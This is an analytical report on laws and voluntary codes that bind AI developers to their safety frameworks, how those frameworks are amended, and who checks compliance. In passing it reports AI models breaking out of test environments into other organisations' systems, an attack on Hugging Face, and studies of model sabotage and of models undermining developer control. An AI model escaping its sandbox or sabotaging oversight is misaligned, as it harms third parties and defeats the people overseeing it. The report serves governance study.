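The EU's AI Act does not directly order developers to follow their own frameworks. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

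Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose Safety and Security chapter does require a framework. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a provider that follows the code complies with the AI Act, while a provider that rejects it must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

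The chapter regulates the contents of a framework more closely than the state laws do. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must describe and justify their criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, and outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Signatories still choose the tiers, but they must justify their choice to a regulator.

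Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must add a changelog that gives a version number and date and explains how and why the framework changed. This applies to every update, so nobody needs to decide whether the change was material.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to reassess their safety framework at least once every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it is no longer adequate or that they are materially failing to adhere to it. They must assess whether the framework still suits the risks of their models and whether they have followed it, including any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment and the reasons for them. If these suggest that they may depart from the framework again, they must draw up a plan to correct the problem.

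To complete its assessment properly, a signatory must therefore ask whether it broke its own rules. It writes the answer itself, and outsiders may never read it. But the European Commission can demand documents, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the AI Act faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the fine is for breaching the Act, a signatory that departs from its framework could still argue that it controlled the risk by other means, although it loses the easiest way of proving that it complied.

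Enforcement depends heavily on whether the Commission has enough people to check compliance. When the chapter was published, the experts who led its drafting warned that the unit responsible for AI safety should grow to 100 staff, and that the Commission would have to change how it recruits to attract technical specialists.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

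The accord could still matter under the law on deception, for example if a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor checks its controls.

| | Duty to follow the framework | Duty to justify changes | Duty to report departures | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | No general duty, but statements about compliance must not mislead | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
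| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | As in California, though a new state office could add one | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (these duties from January 2028) | Yes | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | Yes, through the auditor's annual report on material deviations | An independent auditor reports; a court decides if the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
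| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for those who sign the code | Yes, in a changelog for every update | Signatories must record departures and reasons in their own assessment | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | The company and its external auditor | None |

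### What three violations would cost

Suppose a large developer releases a model without running two of the tests its framework requires, but states in the system card that it ran every required test. If each skipped test counts as a violation and the false statement counts as a third, the developer could pay at most $3 million in California.

Axios cited unnamed sources for the figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which remains unconfirmed. At $70 billion a year, the $3 million penalty would be roughly 0.004% of annual revenue, or about 23 minutes' worth.

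In New York or Illinois, the maximum would be $7 million, or 53 minutes' revenue, if the second and third violations are treated as repeat violations. The developer would argue that all three were first violations because they arose from one release, which would bring the total back to $3 million. If the company's turnover for the relevant year were $70 billion, an EU fine of 3% would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

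These sums depend on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 does not define. The developer could argue that releasing the model too early was a single violation. The Attorney General could argue that each day the model stayed on the market untested was another. Over 90 days, that would raise the maximum penalty for the release to $90 million, or about 11 hours of the developer's revenue.

A related California law, on tools for detecting AI-generated content, treats each day of a breach as a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000 (California Legislature's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*). Legislators left that rule out of SB 53, which suggests that they did not want a daily count. But SB 53 does not define a violation, so a court would not necessarily count one per decision. The statute in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales,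 did not define a violation either, and the California Supreme Court counted the people the sellers had misled rather than each false statement. The case shows that judges choose a unit that suits the purpose of the law. A court could not sensibly multiply $1 million by the number of people who read a system card, and it would not have to, because penalties depend on severity.

Even the higher estimates are small beside what a developer might gain. If waiting for the two tests would have cost the company 1% of one month's revenue, an invented but modest figure, the loss would have been $58 million, about 19 times the $3 million penalty. Considering the penalty alone, the company would be better off departing from its framework even if it were certain to pay. But a court's finding would also help the Federal Trade Commission and investors prove that the company had misled people, and it would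 give customers a reason to go elsewhere.

### Whether these laws reward weak frameworks

A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 exposes a company that wrote "more than 20% of the steps" to penalties that a company that wrote "carefully" would avoid. A lawyer trying to reduce the first company's legal risk would advise it to delete the number, publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change as allowing more flexible judgement. If companies did this, their frameworks would be binding but contain fewer specific commitments to enforce.

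Some proposals would make this worse by rewarding developers even for a weak framework, which SB 53 merely fails to penalise. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

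Defenders of these laws can argue that if a $3 million penalty is too small to make a large company follow its framework, it is also too small to make the company rewrite it. Developers published frameworks before any law required it because they wanted customers, staff and governments to trust them, and they still want that trust. A developer that deletes a threshold must also do so publicly and explain why, and anyone can compare its framework with its competitors'. A vaguer framework makes it harder to persuade a hospital or a bank that the developer's models are safe to buy.

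The European code also limits the problem. A signatory that sells in both Europe and California must justify its risk criteria to the Commission and keep its framework at the state of the art. It could write a weaker framework for California, but anyone who compared the two would ask why they differed.

One could test the objection by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 and counting the commitments an outsider could check. A drop in that number would not prove that SB 53 was responsible, because competition and more capable models also give developers reasons to loosen their commitments.

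The objection that enforcement encourages vague frameworks is strongest for numerical thresholds and fixed deadlines, which are the easiest promises to enforce and also the easiest to delete. This is a reason to require more specific frameworks, as New York does with the words "in detail" and the EU does by requiring justified criteria. It does not show that frameworks would be better if developers were free to ignore them. A legislature could further reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring, for each area of risk, at least one threshold that an outsider can check.

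### Proposals to amend SB 53, and federal law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but later called for California to strengthen SB 53. After its own models and Anthropic's broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

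These changes would address a gap in the present definition of "critical safety incident", which may not cover a model that steals another company's data without injuring anyone. Developers would still set their own thresholds and would not have to report departures from their frameworks. The proposal needs a new bill because California's legislature begins a new two-year session in December 2026, and bills left over from the old one lapse. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them.

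SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law displaces, or "pre-empts", it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to override them. The order could not repeal a state statute, and Illinois passed SB 315 in the following months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate the same models across the country. OpenAI also suggested in its proposals that the states were laying the groundwork for a national standard because Congress had not provided one. Anyone relying on a state law should check whether Congress or a court has since displaced it.

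All three states have planned for possible federal rules. California and New York can let developers satisfy the duty to report incidents by meeting an equivalent federal requirement. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole Act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

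## How AI developers' frameworks provide for exceptions and changes

A law that makes a developer follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework. That strictness depends on the capability thresholds and also on the clauses covering who may accept a risk, which departures a competitor's conduct can excuse, and how the developer can change the text. These clauses are often in an appendix.

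### Which document, and which words

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary and contains the High and Critical thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's designated framework under California's SB 53 and also summarises its framework under the European code. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

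OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework describe the top level of cyber risk in almost the same words, for example as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development if the risk is acceptable. This difference could decide a case. California's Attorney General could argue that the halt rule still counts because OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices, but the argument would be harder than if the rule were in the Frontier Governance Framework, the designated document.

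The halt rule also needs to be read alongside the main text. It appears in a table column headed "guidelines", but that is a weak argument for treating it as optional, because the main text says that Critical capabilities "require" safeguards during development. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which could be before any of them work, but the main text separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The table's wording later caused a dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

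The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. If a model could automate AI research, Anthropic "will" complete ambitious security research projects and keep logs of all critical development work. A developer "should" also be able to argue strongly that even users backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own, so they are not promises by the company.

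| | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verb | "Require", "do not deploy"; sometimes "expect" | Present tense, with "may" for many steps | "We will" for its own plans; "should" for the industry |
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical | Remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level | A model crosses one of four thresholds; for delays, competitors' positions also matter |
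| Action promised | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No release without further safeguards | Specified protections, regular risk reports, and delay in limited circumstances |
| If competitors lack safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No such clause | Usually no duty to delay |
| Who may approve an exception | No separate procedure; the chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | No separate procedure; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and sometimes the board and a trust must approve |
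| How the text changes | An internal safety group advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The legal department oversees changes; material ones go to board bodies for oversight | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust |
| Past versions and reasons | Lists its main changes, but does not promise to publish reasons for later ones | Promises a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material change | Promises the new text by its effective date and a record of differences; keeps old versions online |

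OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, can decide both to release a model and to amend the Preparedness Framework. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but they may act without it. The board can reverse their decisions. A chief executive who ignored the group's advice would have followed the decision procedure, but the release would still depart from the framework if the safeguards did not sufficiently reduce the risk.

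Anthropic separates the two powers, since its board must approve amendments but not most releases. It also uses a form of comply or explain. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of its models, and it must either keep to any description of its safeguards given there or report noteworthy deviations. It will generally report them in a later Risk Report, so the explanation could come months after the deviation.

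### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

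Lowering the safeguards under this clause would be an exception, as this report uses the term, if OpenAI met the conditions. But the conditions could allow a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. It might argue that overall risk would hardly rise, because anyone it refused could already use the rival's model. That argument would be wrong if OpenAI's model were more capable or had many more users, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

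Critics attacked the clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that OpenAI was signalling none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". This overstates the point, since a developer without such a clause could also weaken its safeguards, and might do so without telling anyone. Outsiders would at least know from the public acknowledgement when to ask for evidence.

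Anthropic has written its clause the other way round, as a promise to delay development and release as needed in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which here means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but this duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make that argument themselves. It must then match or exceed their protection. This second promise would not apply if even one of those competitors could not make the argument.

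Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, as it clarified in April 2026. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the Risk Report. This makes it harder for the company to excuse a decision by saying that others are worse, although neither body is obliged to refuse approval.

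A framework can also take account of competitors in how it defines a threshold. Google's framework of February 2025 warned that whether Google adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, published the same month, set its threshold by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Under that test, a rival's release could keep Meta's model below the threshold, because Meta's model would no longer be unique. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons. Because these baselines are fixed, a competitor's later release does not make the same ability seem less dangerous.

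xAI's framework of August 2025 set a target that outsiders could try to check: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

### Anthropic's security change of May 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. These safeguards included protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's filters. ASL-3 did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

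On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) to exclude more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against anyone who had persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers covered, but the footnote excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

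Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger from weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Employees did not significantly affect the risk because only a relatively small number might be able to steal the weights. For models able to do junior researchers' work, the concern was sabotage by the AI inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft.

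These reasons are relevant, but they don't fully answer the objection. One thief could put the weights online and give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The reasons also seem to have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic revised the standard and clarified which attackers it covered. Anthropic doesn't explain, in either the changelog or its page of updates, why it noticed the problem only in the week before the standard first applied.

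Anthropic could adopt a weaker standard only by amending its policy. The exception clause let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve interim measures, but only ones that gave "the same level of assurance" as the standard.

The amendment may not have affected the release, since Anthropic's security might have met the old standard too. Anthropic could have settled this by stating whether it did. Instead, on its page of updates, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision". The amendment was short, but it changed which thieves the company had to guard against.

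On 31 March, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The commitment would have required it to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic could not provide even with interim measures, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of equally capable models until its security was adequate.

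On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no general pledge of this kind. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a combination of three difficulties. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

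Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

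The new version removed some duties and added others. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals, though it describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. If a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of the report.

The policy also now treats uncertainty differently. Under the old text, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold for automated research only if Anthropic determines that it meets the definition. Inconclusive tests, which were one of the reasons for the rewrite, therefore required stronger safeguards under the old rule but may not under the new one.

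The AI governance research centre GovAI concluded in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relied largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

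Other critics objected that the old pledge was unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors took similar precautions, it could have said so in 2023. This is a good objection, because Anthropic already expected then that it could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time it needed them. It has since learned that they are not, but that was always possible. A pledge that allowed for this would probably have earned less trust, as with the firm in the pause example.

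Anthropic's openness counts in its favour. It announced the change prominently, gave unflattering reasons, and did not claim to have kept the old pledge in substance. It also acted before reaching the levels it thought it could not manage, which is better than discovering at the last moment that a pause would mean giving up too much. But even an honest revision can break a promise, and people who had relied on the pledge could not hold Anthropic to it afterwards.

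### Telling a revision from a departure in disguise

Amending a framework can have the same effect as departing from it, even though a release that follows the amended text is not a departure. To judge an amendment, a reader should first apply the old and new versions to the same facts. If both allow the release, it did not depend on the amendment. If only the new version allows it, the developer needs to justify the amendment as thoroughly as it would a departure.

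When a developer changes a criterion is evidence of why it did so. The important date is when the developer learned that the old criterion might bind it, which may be months before the release. A change made before anyone knows the test results is more credible, because the developer cannot be sure whom it will help. A change made close to a decision does not prove bad faith, since people often notice a badly drafted rule when they first have to use it. But the developer could then keep the old rule for the pending decision and change it for later ones.

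Advance notice gives outsiders time to object. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before its effective date, so it may give no advance notice, and SB 53 allows developers to publish up to 30 days after a material change. Whether outsiders spot a change also depends on how the developer presents it. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with most new versions, which let readers find even an altered footnote. A list of highlights is less reliable. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use), a change that the Preparedness Framework's list of 12 key changes does not mention.

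Another way to judge a developer's reason for departing from a promise is to imagine the developer giving it when the promise was first made. The developer could reasonably have said then that it would change a test if new experiments showed that the test did not measure the danger. Difficulty would not have been an acceptable reason, because a promise to take precautions is useful mainly when they are difficult. If the developer already knew the reason and made the promise anyway, it should explain what has changed.

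| Amendment | Timing | Notice | Looser where it was about to apply? | Would the reason have been accepted earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | OpenAI thought its models were close to posing severe risks | Listed among the key changes | Yes, if a rival released a model without comparable safeguards | Doubtful, since competition was foreseeable |
| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | Eight days before a release under the standard | Changelog and marked-up comparison, but labelled "minor" | Yes | Possibly, but Anthropic did not explain why it had not acted earlier |
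| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Before the higher levels applied, but as thresholds became hard to rule out | Prominent, but with no marked-up comparison | Yes, for higher levels | Partly; the political setback was new, but the risk of it was not |

On this evidence, the insider exclusion is the most suspicious of the three. Anthropic gave up far more in version 3.0, but no known release depended on that change. Two weeks before that version, Anthropic had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could automate a junior researcher's work. But that threshold did not require a pause, only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models.

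A later amendment is harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said a model would not cross the threshold if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The definition determines when Anthropic must delay a model or obtain an outside review, so narrowing it means both duties apply in fewer cases. But Anthropic openly described the case it was excluding and explained that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration.

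Developers sometimes depart from a policy before amending it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some of the tasks used to measure autonomy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish a required safety margin. It judged that the risk was minimal in every case. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity about changing tasks, and relaxed the safety margin requirement. These may all have been sensible corrections, and outsiders can assess them because Anthropic separately disclosed the shortfalls, which the new policy alone would not have revealed.

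OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will need the same scrutiny. The company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced the rewrite after determining that its model Astra might already have reached Critical. It gave public notice and, as Constantin reported, plans to involve outside organisations. But in July it had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

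The first rule to compare in a new version is the one on halting development at the Critical level. Under the 2025 text, the halt was to last only until there were specific safeguards strong enough for models at that level, so OpenAI would be following its original plan if it replaced the halt with those safeguards. If it instead gave itself a general discretion to continue, it would be loosening the rule just as the rule began to apply.

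## Who judges whether an AI developer has followed its framework

An AI developer normally judges its own compliance. It writes the criterion, runs the test, interprets the result, decides whether the model met the criterion, and tells the public that it followed its framework.

English lawyers have for centuries distrusted arrangements that let people or bodies judge matters in which they have an interest. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), the College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without its licence. The judge, Sir Edward Coke, objected that the College was both accuser and judge, and that it kept half of every fine. He wrote that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. Courts apply this principle even when they do not suspect actual bias. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a Lord Chancellor's ruling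 in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although the judges were sure that the shares had not influenced him.

The principle binds courts and public bodies, so nobody can use it to overturn a company's decision. But it is a good reason to give less weight to a developer's statement that it followed its framework, because the developer gains from saying so.

### Where the developer has discretion

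Suppose a framework says, "We will not release a model if novices who use it complete, on average, more than 20% of the steps needed to make a known pathogen." The developer tests 50 volunteers, who average 21%. It then learns that two of them have biology degrees and each completed 60% of the steps. Without those two, the average is 19.4%, and the developer releases the model.

The exclusion is defensible, because the criterion concerns novices. But the developer might never have checked anyone's degree if the average had been 15%.

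| Step | Choices open to the developer | What an outsider with access could check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | Choosing 20% and leaving "novice" undefined | The published text and its earlier versions |
| Running the test | How long volunteers have, and whether the model's filters are on | Whether the test plan is older than the results |
| Interpreting the result | Excluding two volunteers | The raw scores, and when the developer wrote its rule on exclusions |
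| Deciding whether the model passes | Treating 19.4% as below 20%, although another 48 people might have averaged 22% | The signed decision and the advice behind it |
| Reporting | Publishing the 19.4% and leaving out the 21% | The system card against the internal record |

Compliance reviewers would not question the choice of 20%, since developers may set their own criteria. In the middle three steps, a developer can depart from its framework without appearing to, because it can defend each small choice and knows which way each will push the result. It could remove much of the suspicion by writing down its rules on exclusions and uncertainty before the test.

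### Judges inside the company

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of the company's own leaders, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. A later dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on one of the group's findings, which outsiders could not check.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. But company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests, so the committee may not hear about a problem that executives have missed or played down. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. On paper, the nonprofit's powers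 are strong. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide safety questions.

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. One of the people leading the research therefore also judged whether it could safely go ahead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the business because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect some of the directors but depend largely on the company for information.

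Other developers have simpler arrangements. Google's February 2025 framework named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates.

These bodies can catch mistakes, and a committee that can delay a release has more immediate power than most outsiders. But none of them is independent in Coke's sense.

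### Developers that report their own breaches

Developers rarely announce that they have broken their own frameworks. The clearest example of such an announcement is still Anthropic's October 2024 account of four shortfalls under its first policy. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic itself chose what to disclose and judged how much risk the shortfalls posed.

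Such admissions may become rarer. Since January 2026, a large developer that admits departing from its Californian framework has given the Attorney General evidence for a penalty. US aviation regulators, facing a similar problem, generally waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach to a system run by NASA. An Australian government review has recommended exploring protections for people who report AI incidents and near misses, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A similar protection for reporting unintentional departures would make sense.

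### Scores from public documents

Anyone can compare a company's promises with what it has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did this for sixteen companies that had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and awarded points only for conduct the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 52% overall but 17% for the commitment to protect model weights from theft, on which eleven companies scored zero.

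A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of security, but the company may have had excellent security and said nothing about it. A company could also score badly without breaking a promise if it never built a model more powerful than the existing frontier, because the commitments covered only such models.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that outside testers received early versions of its o3 model. Such answers fill some gaps in the public record, but they are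 the companies' own accounts. The index grades safety practices in general, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework would still get a poor grade.

Public scoring requires few resources, and no company can prevent it. It works well for checking promises to publish something, because anyone can see whether the document exists, but it could not have revealed that the two volunteers were excluded.

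### Commissioned reviews

A reviewer with access to internal records could find out about the volunteers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues that such reviews would make companies more likely to comply and would reassure outsiders. It also lists drawbacks, such as possible leaks of confidential information and damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach. It suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company can start with a less intrusive review.

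Reviewing a developer's risk assessment is different from reviewing whether the developer followed its framework. METR's list of publications includes outside reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, published in October 2025 and March 2026. Such reviewers judge whether the company's argument about risk is convincing. The argument could be convincing even if the company skipped a step that its framework required, or unconvincing even if the company followed every step.

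### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

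The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication of the findings. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, although it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

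On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level.

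On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of the arrangements, using the companies' and evaluators' published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
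| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
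| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only internally |
| Right to criticise the limits | May say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

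Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also agreed to publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that her team had skipped a required test, and OpenAI did not confirm it, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records before reporting it, though it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. This restriction matters for compliance because employees are often the first to know about a departure.

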